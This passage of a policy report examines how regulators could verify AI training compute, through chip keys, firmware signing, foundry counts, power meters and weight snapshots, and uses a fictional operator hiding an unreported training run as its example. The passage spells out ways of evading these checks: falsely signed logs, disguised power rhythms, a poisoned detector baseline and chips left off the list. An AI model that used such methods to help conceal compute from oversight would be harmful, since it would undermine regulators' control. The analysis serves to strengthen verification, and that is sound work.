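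| Running the verifying server | Report that a chip passed when it failed | Nvidia, unless the verifier runs its own | Probably Google, unless the verifier runs its own |

Nvidia says it destroys all copies of each H100's private key outside the chip during manufacture. It signs all the firmware, and its certificate authority certifies each chip. A list of revoked certificates identifies chips that verifiers should no longer trust. A customer can check a chip's evidence locally instead of using Nvidia's attestation service, but the customer's information about revoked certificates may then be out of date.

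One company therefore also holds all five powers over a bought chip, but a different company operates it. Amazon would need Nvidia's help, or a successful physical attack, to make an Nvidia GPU sign a false record. Nvidia earns a lot of money from Amazon, so it isn't disinterested, but the two companies would at least have to agree to deceive the regulator.

An operator that designed the chip doesn't need such an agreement. Suppose it trains an unreported model on 40,000 in-house chips and sends the regulator signed logs showing that they were idle. The signatures are valid because the operator issued the keys, and the firmware matches an approved version because the operator chose which versions to approve. If the regulator uses the operator's server to check the chips, they all pass. The signatures prove only that the logs came from the operator's systems, which the regulator would also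 know about an ordinary report.

A signed log makes it harder for a data-centre manager to conceal a job, because the manager would need help from the teams that control the keys and firmware, and anyone asked to help might refuse or talk. Signed logs can also protect the operator and its tenants from a dishonest employee. But the company's leadership could still order all the teams to cooperate.

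### Google's TPUs and the Titan chip

Google is the clearest example of an operator with in-house chips. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes Google's TPU v5p chip as "Titan-backed". Titan is Google's own security chip and serves as a hardware root of trust.

In 2017 Google explained how it managed the Titan chips in its servers. It recorded each chip's identity in a registry during manufacture, and its offline certification authority issued identity certificates only when several designated administrators approved. Google thus specified the root of trust, issued the keys and kept the list of genuine chips.

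That explanation is several years older than the TPU v5p, so Google may handle the TPU's keys differently. Google probably signs the TPU's firmware and runs the server that checks it, since it designs the chip and operates the machines. A regulator should ask Google who holds each power and whether anyone outside the company can block its decisions.

Google reportedly tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the report is right, a hyperscaler would struggle to argue that tracking a large fleet is impractical. But a regulator that received only the results of Google's tracking would still be relying on the company.

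The regulator could measure the signal delay from its own landmark server. A quick reply would prove that something with a valid key was nearby, but not that it was the TPU in question, because a company that issues the keys could put one in another computer close to the landmark. To identify the TPU, the regulator would need keys that Google could neither copy nor issue on its own.

When a TPU is installed in a customer's own data centre, its designer and operator are different companies. Google designs the chip and a bank, for example, operates it, just as Nvidia designs GPUs that Amazon operates. Outside owners can also measure the chip's speed, which would help a verifier detect a false specification. Suppose a designer stated that a chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second when it really sustained 5 × 10^14. A training run that the operator reported as 8 × 10^25 operations would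 have used 10^26. Many customers would notice that their chips were 25% faster than advertised, but nobody outside the designer's company could notice this if the chips never left that company's data centres.

Outside firms also help design and produce TPUs. Google, which already works with Broadcom, was in talks with Marvell about a new TPU for running AI models and a memory-processing chip to work alongside TPUs, according to Reuters' *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips* (2026), which cites The Information. Such partners have their own delivery records and could perhaps hold some of the keys. But a supplier that helps design a chip doesn't necessarily control its signing keys, and it may be reluctant to contradict an important customer.

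### Changing who controls the keys

A regulator could require an outside party to take part in issuing keys and approving firmware. Under Google's 2017 arrangement, several administrators already had to approve an identity certificate. A modest first step could be to make one of them an employee of the regulator and require that person's approval. Google could then no longer create an identity for a fictitious chip on its own.

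Firmware needs a similar rule, because it can use a genuine key to sign a false reading. The operator, the regulator and an independent laboratory could each hold one signing key, and the chip would accept only firmware signed by at least two of them. The operator would then have to persuade at least one outside party, but a slow regulator couldn't block an urgent repair that the laboratory supports. This rule would delay updates, because the outside parties need time and skilled staff to examine each one. A long review would leave known flaws open to attackers, though rushing it might remove any protection it offers.

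Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier that doesn't trust a chip's designer might revoke the designer's old key and take over the authority to approve firmware. The verifier would also need to know the fingerprint of honest firmware. If the designer supplied it, it could give the fingerprint of a dishonest version instead. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the two sides create the reference fingerprint together, by simulating a compliant start-up on hardware that protects the operator's secrets.

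The identity key is harder to replace because it is part of the chip. A new certificate doesn't help if the designer kept a copy of the old private key. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so no company has to generate and install it. Someone still has to record which keys belong to real chips, and an outside witness would have to be at the factory when that happens. Having outside parties hold the keys also doesn't verify the hardware, and a government may be able to compel those parties.

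### Opening the design

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, calls it a "proprietary and highly complex system". Outsiders find the system difficult to inspect, and the researchers had to piece together how it worked before they could test it.

An open root of trust lets anyone study the design and look for flaws. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced one such project, Caliptra, in 2022. Companies can build its security block into processors and AI chips while keeping the rest of the chip secret. Google also co-founded OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip. Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. An expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware laboratory does "90%" of its attack testing on open systems, because they are easier to study and their developers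 are more willing to make changes.

Caliptra's specification provides for firmware signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. If Amazon owned an Nvidia chip built this way, both companies could have to approve its firmware. With an in-house chip, the vendor and owner are the same company, so a regulator would want one of the signatures to come from someone else.

Publishing the design of a small security block reveals much less than publishing the design of a whole accelerator, and several companies can share the cost of reviewing it. But a published design doesn't prove what is in a particular chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier must confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. An open design also doesn't determine who issues the keys.

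### Counting chips at the foundry

To stop an operator from leaving chips off the list, a verifier could count them before the operator receives them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's leading GPUs, so inspectors would have few factories to visit. The manufacturer would have to tell the verifier its order sizes, which its customers treat as trade secrets, but it could do so in confidence.

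Inspectors should count finished chips, not just the silicon wafers from which they are cut. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, or 600,000 in all. If inspectors know only that between 70% and 80% of the chips work, the number of usable chips could be from 420,000 to 480,000. That uncertainty of 60,000 chips is enough to hide a cluster of 40,000. Counting chips after testing and packaging would remove most of this uncertainty.

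The verifier would then track the chips to their data centres. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. This would give the verifier a list that the operator didn't write. Chips in use before the count began would need a separate inventory, based at least partly on the operator's records.

### Inspecting and sealing the hardware

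Inspectors can find out what is inside a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. They compare the images with the design the company disclosed, and also have to examine that design for hidden functions. The inspection destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample.

If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration that inspectors can recognise, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

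1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are altered, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If only 1% are altered, the verifier would need 299 chips for the same chance. At $30,000 per chip, the samples would cost about $1.8 million and $9 million before any laboratory work. The verifier has to choose the sample from a complete list of the chips, or the operator could leave out the altered ones. If the designer put the same flaw in every chip, a small sample would contain it, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

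Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up inspection by examining different layers in separate copies of the chip at the same time, which uses up more chips, or by examining only the security block. A company will also be reluctant to disclose its design, particularly to a body that includes foreign rivals.

A tamper-evident enclosure helps detect tampering by the operator after delivery. It surrounds the chip or server and shows visible damage if someone opens it, and the verifier inspects a random sample of enclosures. Petrie and Aarne say an enclosure should fit standard racks, work with air and liquid cooling, rarely give false alarms, and either allow maintenance or tolerate some broken parts. Legitimate repairs complicate verification because someone has to break the seal, and the verifier has to witness the work or replace the seal afterwards.

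Enclosures are most useful for bought chips, where tampering after delivery is the main concern. For an in-house chip, even a perfect seal may protect false firmware or a copied key that the designer put in before delivery.

### Using the verifier's own device

A verifier that doesn't trust the accelerator's keys can measure the accelerator with its own devices, such as the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues suggest. It can get these from suppliers it trusts and design them for security, and the accelerator's designer doesn't need to issue their keys or sign their firmware. Replacing an insecure sensor is also much cheaper than replacing an insecure accelerator.

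The operator also has reason to distrust the device, which might be used to steal its models or sabotage its machines. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that all parties examine, and limits on what the device can send out of the building. The operator could scan the devices and take some apart to check that they match the design. The verifier would need tamper-evident enclosures and inspections for the devices too, because the operator's staff would be near them every day.

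Precise accounting might require a device for every accelerator. Nvidia was forecast to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so manufacturers might have to produce and install millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues think external devices are best suited to rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

Taps also produce too much data to store. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. At that rate, the 5,000 servers needed for 40,000 chips would generate about 43 million terabytes a day. The device would have to record random samples or analyse the traffic as it passed.

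Confidential computing can also be an obstacle here, because on Nvidia's Blackwell chips it encrypts the links between GPUs, which the earlier Hopper chips left unencrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the decryption keys only to analysis chips that the operator supervises, or leaving confidential mode off during normal work. The second option would remove some of the operator's protection against spies and thieves.

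A tap on every chip-to-chip connection would also require changes to proprietary hardware. Google, for instance, designs the links that join its TPUs, so a verifier would need Google's help to tap them. Taps on the ordinary network between servers would be easier to install but would miss more traffic. Even with a complete record, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

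## A worked example of an unreported training run

A fictional operator tells a regulator that it has 200,000 AI chips of its own design and that all of them are serving customers. In fact, 20,000 of them are training a model that the operator has not reported to anyone. These numbers make it possible to compare what an inspector would learn under four sets of rules.

### The assumptions

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
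|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | The operator must report any training run above 10^26 operations, including its own | The number is California's threshold; the duty is invented |
| Declared chips | 200,000 at one site | Invented; roughly 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Google |
| Declared work | Answering requests with finished models; no customer trains anything | A simplification that helps the inspector |
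| Unreported run | The same 20,000 chips, day and night | Invented |
| Speed | A peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, of which the job achieves 40% | Close to an H100 working on 16-bit numbers |
| Power | 1.3 kilowatts per chip, whether it trains or serves | A chip's share of an H100 server at full load |
| People | The operator's leaders ordered the run, and no employee talks | The worst case for the inspector |

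The length of the run follows from the speed:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The 40% is the least certain of these figures. At 30% the run would take 193 days, and at 50% it would take 116.

### The operator's report alone

The inspector receives a correct chip count and a false statement about what the chips are doing, and nothing in the report contradicts the statement. Ansari found that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on computing figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

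An inspector could still check whether the operator's revenue matches its reported chip use. Over 145 days, 20,000 chips provide about 69.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, outside customers would have paid about $139 million for that time, and the inspector could look for their invoices. But if the operator attributes the chips to its own chatbot or search engine, there are no such invoices, and the inspector has to rely on the operator's internal accounts.

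### Adding power meters and site visits

The regulator now puts its own meter on the site's power supply. The site draws 260 megawatts, of which the unreported run uses 26. That is about 170 times the power used to train the language model BLOOM, which took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. But the same 20,000 chips would draw about 26 megawatts if they were serving customers, so the meter reads 260 megawatts either way.

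The reading does put a limit on the total, as the electricity meter did for the smaller site considered earlier. At 40% of peak speed, the 200,000 chips that 260 megawatts can power could perform at most

200,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 1.25 × 10^7 seconds = 10^27 operations

in 145 days. That is ten times the reporting threshold, so the limit can't rule out the run.

Even this limit is looser than it looks, because some operations use much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the most energy-intensive operations on an Nvidia A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. An operator can declare work that might plausibly have needed a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the rest for other work.

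They then calculated an upper bound on the work that could be hidden from a power reading, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak speed. In the worst case the bound was 1.16, or 0.66 if the hidden work used the same 16-bit format as the declared work. It can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster than the declared 16-bit ones. These bounds are cautious, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid a share of at least 0.41. With the most extra checks they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059.

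In the invented case, the 200,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 145 days at peak speed. The unreported run needs 10^26, or 4% of that, so it would fit under even the tightest bound. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from a single older chip. It may also make the meter look more effective than it would be here, because Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator did all the work it declared, while this operator has replaced a tenth of it.

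A faster meter could reveal something about the kind of work the chips are doing. Chips in a large training run compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data centre's power supply and tests a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs at least two meter readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day, but combining a day's windows reduced it to about 0.1% per run.

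The most successful method of disguising the rhythm went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of the simulated runs. In small-scale tests, it needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model.

These results are promising, but nobody has repeated them on a real facility with many chips. The smallest training run in the simulations took a fifth of the AI workload's power, twice the share in the invented case. Separate meters for each hall would help if the run filled one hall. The method also detects a repeating schedule but doesn't identify its purpose, so other programs with a similar schedule set it off. Most real cloud sites have customers who train models, so an inspector there would expect the method to detect training and would still have to find out whose it was.

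A site visit can show how many chips are in the building. At 72 chips to a rack, 200,000 chips fill about 2,800 racks. One person could count them in eight hours, at ten seconds per rack. But a rack being used to train a model looks the same as one being used to answer questions.

The cables are more informative, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than serving does. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections. For example, each group of 128 chips could have fast links within it but only a slow link to the rest of the building, enough to carry text to users but too slow for a large training run. The 20,000 chips would then form about 156 groups that could not easily work together. An inspector could check this by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code. The limit suits an operator that says it only serves customers, but it would be useless in halls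 where the operator or its tenants are allowed to train.

Scher and Thiergart describe another method, in which the operator registers what each chip did and inspectors re-run part of that work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The 200,000 chips provide 694 million chip-hours in 145 days, and the unreported run uses a tenth of them. To rule out a run of this size, inspectors would therefore have to confirm more than 90% of the work the operator registered.

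### Signed logs under the operator's keys

Next, the regulator requires every chip to sign a log of its work, but the operator issues the keys and approves the firmware. The operator uses this control to make 20,000 of the 200,000 chips sign false logs, and every log still has a valid signature.

The outside meter still prevents the operator from logging the 20,000 chips as idle, because idle chips use much less power. In the first of the two power studies, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts. The operator has to claim instead that the chips were doing permitted work, and if it says the work was for outside customers, it would again need invoices to support the claim.

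The logs tell the inspector nothing further about the purpose of the work, however many of them the inspector examines.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what states might do if they don't trust chip monitoring. They could give each other full access to see the programs running on their chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A power meter works well for confirming a shutdown, since chips can't train anything without electricity. But switched-off chips can't serve customers either, so the operator would lose its income from them.

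### Signed logs under outside keys

Suppose instead that the operator cannot issue keys or approve firmware on its own, so its chips sign only true records. Whether those records expose the run depends on what they contain.

A running total of a chip's operations would not reveal the unreported training run, because a chip that had served customers at the same speed would show the same total.

The inspector would learn more from the weight fingerprints, or snapshots, that Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). When a chip is serving customers, the weights stay fixed and should match a model the operator has declared, but during training they change constantly. A snapshot that matches no declared model would give the inspector a reason to ask what the chip was doing.

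Chips need not save snapshots often. If a chip saves them at random moments, on average once every k days, the chance that it saves at least one during a run of T days is

1 − e^(−T ÷ k)

A chip in the 145-day run would have a 99% chance of holding evidence with one snapshot a month, and a 50% chance with one every 209 days.

### How many chips to sample

The inspector doesn't have to read every log. Let f be the unreported run's share of the chips on the operator's list, and d the chance that the record of a chip in the run reveals it. A chip picked at random belongs to the run with probability f, and its record then exposes the run with probability d. One sampled chip therefore exposes the run with probability f·d and fails to with probability 1 − f·d. If the inspector picks n chips independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − f·d)^n, so the chance of detection is

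P = 1 − (1 − f·d)^n

Shavit derived a formula of this kind, in which d is the chance that a chip has saved a snapshot from the run. In the invented case, f, the fraction of listed chips that belong to the run, is 0.1 (20,000 of 200,000).

- If d is 1, 29 chips give a 95% chance of detection.
- If d is 0.5, the inspector needs 59 chips.
- If d is 0, the chance of detection is zero even if the inspector examines all 200,000.

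The operator's report alone leaves d at zero, and so do logs kept under the operator's own keys. Keys held by an outside party, combined with snapshots, can bring d close to 1, and the inspector then needs to examine only about one in every 7,000 listed chips.

The inspector has to pick the chips individually and at random. An operator would normally assign whole racks to a job, and if it does, checking all 72 chips in one rack has only about a 10% chance of finding the run.

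Overestimating d is also dangerous. An inspector who believes d is 0.5 and samples 59 chips expects a 95% chance of detection. If a disguise has reduced d to 0.05, the real chance is 26%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that there was no unreported run.

Researchers have begun to measure something close to d with sensors outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the chip doing permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything that differed. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected, usually within about three seconds, all 188 episodes in which he alternated training with declared work.

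The experiment used one chip and a small model, so it shows what is possible in good conditions. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on 29 chips would produce about 79 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Kimpson also reports two other 2026 studies in which classifiers recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but one caught only 43% of the hardest disguised work. If d were 0.43, the inspector would need 69 chips, which is still a small sample.

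Kimpson's method has a weakness that matters more when the operator is the suspect, because the inspector has to record the permitted work on the operator's own hardware. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Testing the detector on known examples of training exposes this failure in some cases but not all. An inspector would therefore want to control both the sensor and the software on the chip during the recording.

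### Smaller and slower runs

An operator could try to make f smaller by using fewer chips, but the run would then take longer. The table shows how many chips an inspector must sample to have a 95% chance of detecting each run, where every run totals 10^26 operations.

| Chips in the run | Length | f | Sample if d = 1 | Sample with one snapshot every 209 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 72 days | 0.2 | 14 | 50 |
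| 20,000 | 145 days | 0.1 | 29 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 0.05 | 59 | 79 |
| 5,000 | 579 days | 0.025 | 119 | 127 |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 0.01 | 299 | 299 |

The required sample grows more slowly in the last column because a longer run gives each chip more time to save a snapshot, which raises d.

A slower run also goes through more inspections. If the inspector checks six randomly chosen chips every month and each has a complete record of that month's work, the 20,000-chip run would go through about 29 checks before it finished, and a 2,000-chip run about 289. The chance of detection would be 95.3% for the larger run and 94.5% for the smaller one, so spreading the work over four years would give the operator almost no benefit. Shavit similarly calculated that using fewer chips for longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%.

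### Chips missing from the list

The operator can do better by leaving the 20,000 chips off its list. It reports 180,000 chips and gives the inspector access to all of their records. None of the listed chips belongs to the run, so f is 0 and sampling can't find the run, even with perfect logs and outside keys. Omitting only some of the chips also helps the operator. If it omits 15,000 and lists the other 5,000, f falls to 0.027 and the inspector has to sample 110 chips instead of 29.

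Sampling depends on a complete list of chips, so better logs can't solve this. Shavit's proposal therefore also included a directory of who owns each chip.

If the unlisted chips are in the same building, meters and site visits become much more useful. The 180,000 listed chips should draw 234 megawatts, but the meter shows 260. An operator that designed the chips might explain the gap by claiming that each uses 1.44 kilowatts, so the inspector should measure the power used by a few racks. The inspector can also reverse the sampling by choosing chips on the floor and looking for them on the list. One chip in ten is unlisted, so checking 29 chips again gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

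If the chips are in another building, the inspector needs a count from the factory. Suppose the factory delivered 200,000 chips and the operator says that 20,000 have failed. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 900 chips would fail each year, so 20,000 failures would take about 22 years.

Older chips that predate the factory count are harder to trace. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers training runs spread over many sites. These are less efficient than runs on a single cluster and need more hardware, so a registry that covers most chips makes them hard to hide. But the paper warns that operators are getting better at combining different kinds of chips, so they could use unregistered older ones to push a run over a threshold without the regulator noticing.

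### What an inspector should demand

The evidence an inspector should demand depends on which records the operator can write by itself. If the operator designed its own chips, more of the evidence has to come from the factory and the inspector's own equipment.

Staff interviews and whistleblower protections belong in all three cases. Baker and colleagues think these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while the technical methods still need substantial work. The invented example assumed that no employee would disclose the run, which a real operator could not count on for 145 days.

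| What to establish | Neocloud | Hyperscaler using bought chips | Hyperscaler using its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The chip maker's delivery records and lenders' collateral lists | The chip maker's delivery records and a count on site | A count at the factory and another on site |
| Total work | Tenants' invoices and an outside power meter | An outside power meter for each hall and logs signed with the chip maker's keys | An outside power meter for each hall, and the inspector's own tests of a chip's speed and power use |
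| Purpose of the work | Tenants' declarations, checked against a random sample of signed records | Snapshots from randomly chosen chips, compared with the operator's declared models | The same snapshots, under keys and firmware the operator can't change alone, plus the inspector's own sensors |
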